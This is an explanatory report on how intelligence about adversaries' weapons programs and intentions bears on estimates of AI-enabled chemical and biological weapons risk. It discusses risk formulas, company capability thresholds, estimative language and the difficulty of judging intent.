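# Intelligence on adversary weapons programs and intentions in estimates of AI misuse risk

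## What are the two kinds of secret, and why does the difference matter?

People who estimate AI misuse risk try to work out how much an AI system, such as a chatbot or a protein design program, adds to the chance that someone will kill or injure large numbers of people with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. AI companies make these estimates when deciding whether and how to release a model, and governments and independent researchers make them too. Anyone making an estimate needs to know about the weapons themselves, and about which states and groups want such weapons, what they already have and what they are planning. Governments keep much of both kinds of knowledge secret.

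*The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026), a February article in Time, argues that AI companies and the institutions advising them lack the classified intelligence needed to understand threats from states and non-state groups. Rebecca Hersman used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Pentagon that works against weapons of mass destruction, and Cassidy Nelson works on biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They say government officials also lack information, because they do not fully understand what the models can do and do not have the companies' records of suspicious users. As a result, they think, most attention goes to the threat of a lone terrorist with a pandemic virus, and far less goes to states, terrorist groups, chemical weapons or explosives. They want partnerships in which staff with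 security clearances from both sides work together, and in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Hersman has since argued for a dedicated center.

Hersman and Nelson's article is an opinion piece, and it gives little evidence that missing intelligence causes the failings it lists, such as some companies publishing tests of whether a model could help start a pandemic but giving no details on chemical or improvised explosive attacks. They suspect that companies are retreating from safety commitments partly because they lack classified data. But "classified intelligence" covers both technical knowledge of weapons and knowledge of who has them or might use them. A company that wants to know whether its model would help somebody make a nerve agent needs a chemist who understands nerve agents, but doesn't need to know which governments have them. Their complaint about the lone virus terrorist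 does involve the second kind, because whether lone attackers deserve so much attention depends on which attackers actually exist, and testing a model can't settle that.

### Knowledge of weapons and knowledge of adversaries

Many chemical and biological agents spoil. A program that cannot keep its agent potent in storage has to make it shortly before use, which limits what a commander can do with it. How to stabilize a given agent is technical weapons knowledge, meaning information on how to make and use a weapon, whoever the user may be. Adversary intelligence includes whether a particular government's laboratories have managed to stabilize that agent.

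The technical method behind a weapon can be public while a state's progress on it is secret, or the reverse. Like weapons makers, makers of vaccines and pesticides have to keep their products from spoiling, and they publish some of what they learn, so parts of the chemistry may be public. A government using that chemistry in a weapons program hides its work, though, and a foreign agency that finds out will usually hide the fact that it knows. By contrast, North Korea has announced its nuclear tests, while the design of a working warhead remains among the most closely guarded information any state holds.

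Researchers disagree about how open the technical side is. LaLonde, Tobias and colleagues (2024), in *Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology*, a study for the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, stressed tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through laboratory work and seldom write down. They thought AI highly unlikely to give dramatic capabilities to an unskilled person. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security, and they cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. One bomber's case is limited evidence about pathogens, but the 2024 judgment concerned much weaker models than today's. Experiments can narrow this dispute, since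 researchers can put novices in a laboratory, give half of them a chatbot and compare the results, but there is no such experiment for finding out what weapons a foreign ministry of defense has.

Information about intentions also goes out of date faster than technical knowledge. Technical knowledge can stop being secret, and the people who hold the unwritten part of it can retire or die, but it does not become false. A compound breaks down at the same temperature now as it did in 1950. A report on intentions can be out of date within months because a leader falls, a war starts or a group loses its only member interested in chemistry.

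Facts about what an adversary can do fall somewhere between the two kinds of secret. A finding that a state can stabilize an agent will probably hold for years, but a finding that it cannot becomes false the day its laboratory succeeds, without any announcement. So a company that hires a retired weapons chemist can use the advice for a long time, whereas a briefing on who is seeking weapons needs regular updates. A company that received one good briefing and then lost access might be worse off than it thinks, because the outdated information would still feel like inside knowledge.

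### Who might attack

A threat actor is a person, group or state that might carry out an attack. Analysts usually ask about its intent (what it wants or has decided to do) and its capability (what it can do with its people, materials, facilities and know-how). *Converging Risks*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), groups actors, intentions and capabilities as the "threat" in a standard risk formula.

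*Dark Speculation* (2025) takes up an idea from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. He suggests that few people both know how to make a bioweapon and want to use one, but that AI could give the necessary skills to those who want to. If that is right, the size of the danger depends heavily on how many people want to use a bioweapon, which is a question for adversary intelligence.

Four classes of threat actor cover most of what the estimates discuss, and they differ mainly in people, money and time.

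Lone individuals work by themselves or with a friend or two. LaLonde and colleagues imagine a dabbler seeking a traditional pathogen and a disgruntled graduate student trying to make one worse, so this class ranges from the nearly ignorant to the fairly well trained. Organized groups, such as terrorist organizations and violent sects, have members, funds and premises but nobody with deep expertise in the weapon they want. Expert-backed teams have trained scientists. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives the example of a program with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. State programs have government laboratories, staff who may stay for a whole career, and territory where no police force will interrupt them. An insider, somebody with legitimate access to a laboratory or its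 materials, can belong to any of the four.

The classes of actor matter because AI does not help them equally. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors gain mostly information and help with troubleshooting, but are still limited by their own practical skills. Groups can pool skills and put the same information into practice. States may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but a modest improvement could have a larger absolute effect where specialists and advanced equipment are already in place. A single figure for how much a model helps will therefore mislead readers unless they are also told which actors it applies to.

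Companies often describe threat actors vaguely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collected every description of a threat actor in the published safety policies of twelve AI developers, as they stood in April 2026. Amazon wrote of "a non-subject matter expert", OpenAI of "novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background, and Google DeepMind of "low to medium resourced actors". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor at all. Zhang proposes a form with six entries: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Each entry has tiers, so a company would have to replace "well-resourced" with a range such as one to ten million dollars.

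This would make evaluations easier to compare. But all six entries concern what an actor can do, and none covers what it wants. Zhang deliberately leaves out identity and affiliation because the form is for hypothetical attackers. An evaluator can fill it in accurately for a team of twenty with a private laboratory and six months to work, without knowing how many such teams exist, if any.

In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic says it has in mind teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors". This raises a similar difficulty, because deciding what is realistic takes some knowledge of actual threat actors. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged the likelihood of an attack from the public record, in which terrorists have used chemical and biological weapons rarely and with limited casualties. It also consulted outside experts, including the consulting firm Deloitte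 and the biosecurity organization SecureBio. It cites no secret intelligence on this point. Anthropic redacts some details of the organizations it works with, so its published reasoning may be incomplete, but what it has published fits Hersman and Nelson's description.

Their description of governments also has some support. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company had disrupted over eight months, includes biological misuse among its seven areas of harm. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, told The New York Times that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. If he is right, a private company now collects a form of adversary intelligence in its own server logs, where no agency would ordinarily look.

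### How agencies learn things, and what they protect

Intelligence agencies learn about weapons programs in a few main ways. Human sources are people with access, such as officials, scientists or suppliers, who agree to talk. Intercepts are communications that an agency captures, such as calls, messages and data traffic. Imagery, mostly from satellites, shows buildings, vehicles and construction. Open material includes scientific papers, company registers, procurement notices, court files and social media, and analysts outside government can use it too.

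The two kinds of secret supply different facts. A satellite can photograph a new building with unusual ventilation, but learning what the building is for takes a person or an intercepted message. *Biological Intelligence in the AI Era*, from the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute, makes the related argument that anyone who monitors biological threats must assess who may gain access to the technology as well as track the technology itself.

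Classification often protects how an agency learned a fact, and the fact itself may be dull. Suppose an agency learns that a government decided to restart a dormant program at a meeting of only six people. If the agency published the decision, that government would know to look for an informant among those six. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, likewise says that some intelligence may be too sensitive to share with AI companies because it could reveal sources or methods.

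American rules on declassification reflect both reasons for secrecy. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, provided for most classified records to be declassified automatically after 25 years and nearly all the rest after 50. It made exceptions beyond 50 years for records that would identify a human source or reveal key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Those design concepts are still true after half a century and therefore still dangerous. There is no separate exception for what a foreign leader intended 50 years ago, though a record of those intentions can stay classified if it would identify the person who passed them on.

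When an agency does share a judgment, it often removes the source first. The recipient then gets a sentence such as "State X probably retains a stockpile", with little means of checking it, and their conclusion depends heavily on how they interpret "probably".

### What "probably" means

Intelligence agencies use a fixed vocabulary for likelihood, known as estimative language. In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, sets this vocabulary in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysts choose from one of two parallel sets of terms, and ODNI strongly discourages mixing them.

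| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is rated separately from likelihood. It depends on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic, and how well the analysts understand the subject. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst might also put the chance that a sealed building makes weapons at 50%, but with low confidence, because they have no evidence either way. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so a careful report would read, "State X probably retains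 a stockpile. We have low confidence in this judgment." Analysts must also describe whatever affects the quality of their sources, including the sources' age and the possibility that an adversary is feeding them false information.

The rules on confidence followed the flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs, which preceded the 2003 invasion. The US National Intelligence University (NIU) lists that estimate among those that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress called for checks on whether intelligence products properly express uncertainty, and in 2007 the first version of Directive 203 required analysts to state their level of confidence and the basis for it.

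The scale helps people estimating AI misuse risk because it turns a word into a range of probabilities they can use in a calculation, which they can't do with an unexplained phrase like "serious concern". But the bands are wide, and in relative terms they are widest at the bottom. "Likely" leaves the probability uncertain by a factor of about one and a half, "very unlikely" by a factor of four, and "almost no chance" by a factor of five. The scale has no terms for probabilities below 1 percent. An analyst who thinks a group has one chance in thirty of trying to build a biological weapon, and another who puts it at one in ninety, would both write "remote", but the first figure gives three times as many expected deaths as the second.

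## Where do facts about adversaries enter an AI misuse estimate?

A threefold difference in the chance of an attempt becomes a threefold difference in expected deaths because the people who estimate misuse risk multiply. They start with the attempt rate (N), the expected number of serious attempts a year by a given class of threat actor. They multiply it by the chance that an attempt succeeds (P), and then by the harm a success would do (H), which for chemical and biological weapons usually means deaths:

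risk = N × P × H

Lone individuals, organized groups and states have different values, so an estimator works out the product for each kind of attacker and adds the products together. AI's contribution is the total with the AI system minus the total without it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the difference for a single kind of attack as

added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × H₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × H₀)

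where 1 marks the values with AI and 0 marks the baseline. Most testing of AI models concerns P. But AI could also raise N, by attracting people who would otherwise have thought the project hopeless, or raise H, by helping an attacker choose a deadlier weapon.

### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose that small groups make one serious attempt every five years (N = 0.2 attempts a year), that a success would kill 10,000 people, and that a chatbot raises their chance of success from 0.01 to 0.02. Expected deaths rise from 20 to 40 a year, so the chatbot adds 20. If there are two attempts a year instead (N = 2), it adds 200. The chatbot doubles the chance of success in both cases, so an evaluator could not find out which case is real by testing it.

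If the chatbot also leads more groups to try, so that N rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while P doubles, expected deaths reach 60, of which AI has added 40. Half of those 40 come from more groups deciding to try.

Suppose a state has a 1% chance of attacking each year (N = 0.01), and a successful attack would kill a million people. If the state already has a working weapon, AI might raise its chance of success from 0.8 to 0.85, which adds 500 expected deaths a year. If its program has barely started, AI might raise the chance from 0.05 to 0.5, which adds 4,500. An estimator who knew everything about the AI model and nothing about the state couldn't choose between those figures. Without AI, the state with the working weapon is far more dangerous, at 8,000 expected deaths a year against 500, so ranking states by how dangerous they already are would give the wrong order for how much risk AI adds.

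Ratios are misleading here too. An increase from 0.8 to 0.85 is an uplift of about 6 percent, but it adds 25 times as many deaths as doubling the small groups' chances did when N was 0.2.

### Which steps need adversary intelligence?

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a research organization, turned the formula into a six-step procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They developed the method on cyber attacks but also intend it for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

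| Step | What the modelers do | What they need to know about adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose scenarios | Combine actors, targets and types of attack, then drop the implausible combinations | Which actors exist and what they might plausibly attempt |
| 2. Build the model | Split each scenario into number of actors, attempts per actor, steps of the attack, and damage | Little, beyond the route an actor would take |
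| 3. Estimate the baseline | Put a figure on every part, without AI | How many actors there are, how often they try, how far they get |
| 4. Choose indicators | Pick tests of AI ability that bear on the steps | Nothing |
| 5. Estimate uplift | Ask experts how each figure would change if attackers had a model with given abilities | What each actor lacks, and whether AI would tempt others to try |
| 6. Combine | Run simulations that turn the separate figures into a range for the total | Nothing new |

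Step 3 needs the most facts about adversaries. Murray and colleagues rely on historical rates, incident reports and review by specialists. To test the review, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. The test works because cyber attacks are common and specialists know them well. Someone reviewing the odds that a particular government can mass-produce a particular agent would need to know how far that government has got, and people who know that have usually learned it under a security clearance.

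Step 1 has a less obvious version of the same problem. For cyber attacks, Murray and colleagues narrowed down 560 possible combinations of actor, target and method, partly by asking which had been prevalent. They admit that this favors historically common scenarios, but think that is acceptable when looking twelve months ahead. A secret weapons program has no public history, so the same filter would tend to remove it.

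To save effort, step 5 skips uplift estimates for any part of a cyber attack whose baseline chance of success is already above 85 percent. This is sensible because AI can't add much there, but applying the shortcut to a state weapons program requires knowing which parts the state has already mastered. The paper also leaves out any link between P and N, though it acknowledges that more people may try when success becomes likelier.

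### Why the method gives figures for cyber attacks and not for biology

Anterola and colleagues applied this approach to both. For cyber attacks, they started from an estimate of about $500 billion a year in worldwide damage (range $100 billion to $1 trillion) and calculated that the most advanced models, if anyone could use them, would add roughly $68 billion a year. Many of their inputs are their own illustrative guesses. They adjusted the baseline figures for different kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, and they place real weight only on the conclusion that the added damage exceeds $1 billion, a benchmark from California law. Still, the calculation rests on events that can be counted, such as the 859,532 complaints of internet crime the FBI received in 2024.

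The paper assigns no value to N or H for biology. It treats the rate of sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era as effectively zero, nobody has observed a complete one succeed, and the casualty count is hypothetical. Experts can guess, but there is no record of attacks to correct their guesses against. The biological half of the paper therefore deals only with P, which it splits into stages from planning to delivery. An attacker must complete every stage, so help with the easy ones changes P little while a hard one remains.

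Murray and colleagues see one consolation, which is that the absence of attacks puts an upper limit on the risk. That limit applies to N multiplied by P. In the small-group example, N = 0.2 means one success every 500 years and N = 2 means one every 50 years. A thirty-year record would more likely than not contain no successes in either case, so the absence of attacks is compatible with both, although AI adds ten times as many deaths when N = 2. The public record can also miss attempts that count towards N, such as a plot that police broke up without announcing it.

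Anterola and colleagues say they could not set a biological threshold because evidence about P is missing. They say no existing test covers the whole chain, still separates strong models from weak ones, and is accepted by the research community. They would have experts estimate the uplift at each stage, then trigger safeguards when a model multiplies the chance of success by an agreed factor, such as two. Better tests would make that rule workable. But the rule gives the same result whether N is 0.2 or 2, so even with the evidence on P, the question of how many people are trying would remain.

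### An estimate that does include the attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, did put a number on the attackers, for one narrow case. Working at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, he considered one to five people, not directed by any state or terrorist organization, who release an engineered virus and cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. His model multiplies six quantities:

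- the number of people with the relevant education and money;
- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory;
- the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles, such as the police;
- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that a release becomes an epidemic;
- the deaths if it does.

He then imagined an AI system that enabled an extra 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped with planning. In his estimate, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rose from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, an increase of 12,000. His credible range with AI was wide, from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work, and their median estimates with AI were lower, at 0.6 percent and 8,000 deaths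 a year.

The inputs vary widely in quality. Righetti estimated the number of people by scaling up American statistics on degrees and household wealth to the world, which gave about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million science graduates and 200 million others. He based the estimate of deaths on the history of natural pandemics. He rated the evidence for both as high quality. He rated the evidence for laboratory skill as low quality, and his estimate combined published judgments, error rates in other technical work, and a survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters.

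This model's estimate of laboratory success depends partly on facts about attackers. A person who keeps trying for a year is much more likely to succeed than one who gives up after a month, so Righetti needed to know how long terrorists persist. He drew on case studies of past plots and, as a sanity check, looked at how long people stick to diets and gym memberships. He estimated that about 8 percent of those who put in one month would still be trying after twelve. AI would therefore need to help novices succeed within three to six months to make a large difference, because most of them would have quit by then.

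The share of people who would try in a given year is the input that depends most directly on intent. He put it at 0.3 per million for people with laboratory biology doctorates, 0.03 for science graduates and 0.01 for everyone else. To get these figures, he compared known attempts to obtain biological agents with rarer and more common kinds of violence, including plots to kill American presidents. He assumed that any unrecorded attempts roughly cancel out any recorded attempts by people who wanted a biological weapon but not an epidemic. His credible range for people with the doctorates is 0.03 to 3 per million, and he notes that national security agencies may hold private data on the question.

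Ricin, a plant toxin, gives an idea of how that data might change an estimate. Righetti counted about eight public ricin incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists he spoke to felt strongly that more than ten people a year intended to use it, a rate over thirty times higher. They may be wrong, and an undercount for ricin might not apply to engineered viruses, which far fewer people would know how to pursue. But if it did, every death figure in his estimate would rise thirtyfold with no change in the AI system.

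He makes another assumption about intent, which is that AI doubles the rate of trying among everyone without a doctorate. Multiplying his central inputs by hand gives a yearly chance of about 0.17 percent without AI and 1.4 percent with it (his simulations, which sample the whole ranges, give slightly lower figures). If the rate of trying stays the same, the figure with AI falls to about 0.8 percent. Nearly half of what AI adds in that calculation comes from a guess that people will be more willing to try, which laboratory tests can't check.

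### What company thresholds leave out

AI companies mostly don't estimate N. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company says a model needs stronger safeguards. In the version of Anthropic's policy effective from July 8, 2026, the lower of the two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons covers systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Whether a model crosses that threshold doesn't depend on how many such people want a weapon.

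OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, has a similar level called "High". A model reaches it if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI was still using these levels to classify models after GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model.

Google DeepMind's threshold is worded differently. As Anterola and colleagues quote it, the 2025 version covered help to actors with low to medium resources only if it resulted in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is N × P × H, so Google needs some estimate of N, stated or not, to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind said that it drew on public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgment, and it called the resulting harm estimates "highly uncertain".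 Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April 17, keeps the same class of actor and adds a lower level for harm that is "significant" but not "severe", according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reported that a Google DeepMind vice president said in July that the company had not yet reached a critical level.

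There is a decent case for leaving N out. A company can test what its model does for a novice, an outside auditor can repeat the test, and nobody has to defend a guess about the number of would-be mass murderers. If the safeguards are cheap, the company may as well add them once the model has the ability. The omission matters more when the company has to choose between precautions. Thresholds that omit N can't show whether to spend the next million dollars on novices with viruses or on organized groups with chemical weapons, or how much inconvenience to legitimate biologists a safeguard justifies.

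As a baseline, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic suggests, for its higher threshold, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A date is a convenient way to approximate what attackers already have, and it's a fair one for novices, who have little besides public tools.

Researchers can also directly measure how much AI models help novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. Running the trial required no secret information. A year earlier, Righetti had written that he knew of no public study of how non-experts perform at such work, and a trial like this can replace some of the guesswork in his figure for laboratory skill. However,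 a trial of this size could miss a modest gain, and the models are now more than a year old. The trial also did not measure how many people outside the laboratory would want to use the skill.

### Why the higher thresholds depend more on the adversary

In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons. By April 2026 the corresponding threshold referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and to significant help towards weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. As Anterola and colleagues recount, Anthropic then conceded in the documentation for its model Claude Opus 4.7 that, on a literal reading, many models already gave such help. It rewrote the threshold the following month.

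In the present wording, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace the scarce expertise that is "currently the primary barrier" to new chemical and biological weapons with potential for catastrophic harm. A well-resourced team could then use the model instead of recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model reaches OpenAI's top level, "Critical", if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the engineering work without human help.

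Testing can show whether a model performs like one of those specialists, but not whether any real team lacks one. A government that employs two such people would gain little from the model, while a government whose only specialist has just retired might gain a great deal, much like the two versions of the state in the illustrative calculation. Expertise may not be the main barrier for every program, since some might have the people but lack a production site.

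A date-based baseline, such as the public tools of 2023, describes an undergraduate's starting point quite well, but not that of a state laboratory with decades of unpublished results, trained staff and old equipment. An evaluator needs to know the laboratory's own starting point to tell how much a model adds, and the government that runs the laboratory has strong reasons to hide it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is consistent with this. It rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new ones "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", and it described the scenario for new weapons as inherently uncertain. State programs mostly fall outside these policies. Anterola and colleagues mapped actors onto the companies' thresholds as of spring 2026 and found that a state program with a new agent fell outside even the highest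 levels at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that Google DeepMind had no equivalent.

Adversaries' abilities also affect how well a company must protect its model weights, the files that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Once a model crosses the higher threshold, Anthropic recommends security that could withstand well-resourced and well-staffed attackers, and says the exact standard depends on the capabilities of "the strongest and most plausible threat actors".

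## Why is intent harder to see than capability?

Which threat actors are strongest is a question about capability. Which are plausible is also a question about intent, and intent is usually much harder to observe. Defense analysts have long multiplied the two. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the formula to a 1958 paper by the American political scientist J. David Singer:

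threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer, writing about Cold War disarmament, argued that states should put their weapons in the custody of the United Nations. He multiplied capability by intent, so the perceived threat disappears when either is zero. Britain has nuclear missiles that could destroy Toronto, but Canadians don't fear them. A sect that wants an epidemic but has no laboratory, money or training isn't much of a threat either. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat faded because the Soviet Union fell and its hostile intent disappeared with it, while the weapons remained. Russia has far fewer warheads today than in 1991, yet its neighbors fear it more than they did in the 1990s.

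AI mainly raises capability, so the threat it adds is the rise in capability multiplied by intent. As with the attempt rate, underestimating intent by a factor of ten means underestimating AI's contribution by the same factor. Errors that large are easy to make because intent is close to zero for most governments and nearly all individuals.

The formula also treats the two terms as independent, but they may not be. Experts at a workshop described a state's intent as depending on both its incentives and its capabilities, Paxton (2024) reports in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a volume from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). A government may start wanting a weapon once it learns that one has become easy to make. Righetti's guess that AI would double the rate of attempts among people without doctorates applies much the same idea to individuals.

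### What each one leaves behind

A weapons program needs a building, equipment, raw materials and people with rare skills. A satellite can photograph the building, a customs officer can notice the equipment, and colleagues abroad may wonder why a productive scientist has stopped publishing. Capability also tends to change slowly, so an old photograph is still somewhat useful.

Capability estimates can still go wrong. Nye (1996), who had recently chaired the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates, gave a US commission on intelligence a hypothetical example in *Testimony of Joseph Nye*. Analysts could say that Iran would need about ten years to make a nuclear weapon on its own, but that estimate would mean little if the breakup of the Soviet Union put material and experts on the black market. Even then, the material has to cross a border and the experts have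 to live somewhere, so an agency has something to look for.

Intent may exist only in the heads of a leader and a few advisers, and it can change overnight while the buildings, equipment and staff stay the same. Paxton argues that states probably want biological weapons for security, prestige or regime survival, not just to have them. Their interest in the weapons shifts with those goals, so an outsider has to follow the politics as well as the program.

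Intent is also easier to hide. A government that has signed a treaty against a weapon must spend money to disguise its factory, but it can hide its plans by keeping quiet. A leader may also order research just to keep open the option of building the weapon, in which case there is no decision yet to discover.

### Secrets and mysteries

Nye separated secrets from mysteries. A spy can steal a secret, such as the size of the warhead on the SS-20, a Soviet missile. No spy can steal the answer to a mystery, because the people who would have to supply it don't know it either. His example was whether Boris Yeltsin would still be in power in Russia a year later, which Yeltsin himself did not know. (He was.)

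Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the same council, makes a similar distinction between puzzles and mysteries in Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*. Puzzles have answers, and more information helps to solve them. The answer to a mystery depends on things that haven't happened yet, and analysts may have too much information about it. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, warnings from FBI agents in Minneapolis and Phoenix were lost among many other threat reports, and nobody followed them up. Afterward, investigators easily found the hijackers' trail.

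Treverton thinks US agencies went wrong on Iraq's weapons by treating them as a puzzle, a question with a definite answer, when they might have asked whether Saddam Hussein feared his local enemies enough to boast of weapons he lacked. Whether Iraq had the weapons did have a definite answer. But Treverton is useful in pointing out that analysts neglected Saddam's motives, which might have changed how they read the technical evidence.

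Intent can be a secret or a mystery. If a leader has ordered an attack for the spring, a well-placed informant can report the order. If the leader would use a weapon only when an invading army neared the capital, the informant can at best report that condition, and whether it is ever met depends partly on other governments.

People who estimate AI misuse risk can tolerate some unanswerable questions about intent, because they need the rate of misuse rather than the identity of each person responsible. Insurers similarly don't need to know which houses will burn. Among 20 million science graduates, one person's indecision hardly affects the rate. But there are only a handful of governments to average over, so one undecided leader can change the total.

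### Why biology is the hardest case

In the nuclear field, capability gives some hint of purpose. Civilian reactors and bomb programs share a lot of technology, but a government with a large stock of weapons-grade uranium has few innocent explanations for it. In biology, an innocent explanation is nearly always available, because the same laboratory, strain and protocol can serve a vaccine or a weapons project.

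*Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), a CSET brief, compares the steps of a malicious project with those of legitimate research. Most of the steps are the same because both rely on the same underlying science. The projects differ at the start, in the idea behind the work, and near the end, when somebody turns the agent into a weapon and releases it. An outsider can't see the idea and wants to act well before the release. Anthropic has had the same trouble judging intent from some of its users' biology questions.

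The Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons, contains no list of forbidden pathogens or technologies. As NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) explains, it defines a biological weapon by intent, so the definition has survived a great deal of technological change. But this also means that nobody can prove a violation from a lab's stored samples alone.

Paxton relays the view of Gregory Koblentz, a scholar of biological weapons, that these weapons fall into the worst possible category because outsiders struggle to tell offensive work from defensive work and attacking is easier than defending. Under these conditions, a country that only wants protection can frighten its neighbors into starting their own programs. The claim that attacking is easier is disputed, since some experts think defense has the advantage and defense officials often say that biological weapons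 have no military use.

Even disclosure may not settle the purpose of a project. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the Pentagon and the CIA had run secret projects that involved building a small plant for biological agents, testing bomblets of Soviet design and engineering a strain of the anthrax bacterium. The agencies said the work was defensive and legal, but critics at home and abroad still questioned it.

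Errors about purpose lead to errors in counts of weapons programs. Paxton cites the researcher Poor Toulabi, who argues that vague definitions and credulous use of sources have led scholars to overestimate the number of programs significantly. Studying the technology more closely doesn't necessarily improve agencies' assessments. The International Security policy brief *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* criticizes many American assessments for emphasizing narrow technical details over the social and scientific factors that affect terrorist threats.

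### How observers infer intent anyway

Some theorists would give up on judging intent. John Mearsheimer, a leading advocate of offensive realism, holds that states must assume the worst about each other, so a rival's power is effectively the measure of the threat. Tang, in *Fear in International Politics*, contrasts this with the position that states should not always assume the worst. He argues that neither position follows from the other premises of international relations theory, so each has to be a starting assumption.

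Assuming the worst means setting intent to its maximum in Singer's formula. A general deciding how many troops to station on a border may reasonably do that, and Nye described generals who ask analysts for their worst estimate instead of their best one. But the assumption badly distorts an estimate of expected deaths, because it makes every country with a good vaccine institute a probable attacker. AI then appears to add the most risk wherever it helps the most biologists.

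A more moderate version treats a change in capability as evidence of intent. An arsenal should carry more weight than a peaceful speech, because anyone can make a speech but a peaceful government would rather spend the money for an arsenal on something else. This reasoning works better for tank divisions than for vaccine plants, which a peaceful government would also pay for.

The political scientist Robert Jervis warned in *Hypotheses on Misperception* that people tend to see what they expect to see, especially when the evidence is ambiguous. Evidence about a biology laboratory is highly ambiguous. Jervis (1988) later described how misreading an adversary can lead to war. Leaders may think a dangerous policy is safe, but assuming the worst is also dangerous, because they may decide late in a conflict that war is inevitable and that striking first is the only way to limit the destruction.

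Keren Yarhi-Milo, then at Princeton, studied how governments judge an adversary's intentions. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), she reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. Her cases were the Carter and second Reagan administrations' views of the Soviet Union and Britain's view of Nazi Germany in the 1930s. In all three, leaders and intelligence services used different indicators. Leaders relied on personal impressions and on the adversary's behavior, which they interpreted through their existing beliefs. Intelligence services relied mainly on the adversary's military strength.

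Carter's secretary of state and his national security adviser disagreed about what Soviet intervention in Africa meant, and neither based his view on the Soviet arms buildup. Carter changed his mind after the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, partly because he felt that Leonid Brezhnev, whom he had met six months earlier, had betrayed him. American intelligence analysts, meanwhile, expected Soviet policy to become more aggressive as Soviet strength grew.

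The two groups' views diverged under Reagan. He came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev over four summits, and by mid-1988 he thought Soviet aims had changed. The agencies' joint estimates did not change until mid-1989. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell, the agencies were still warning of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

Neville Chamberlain returned from their meeting in September 1938 with the impression that Hitler was "a man who could be relied upon". The British chiefs of staff counted German forces instead, and in April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942.

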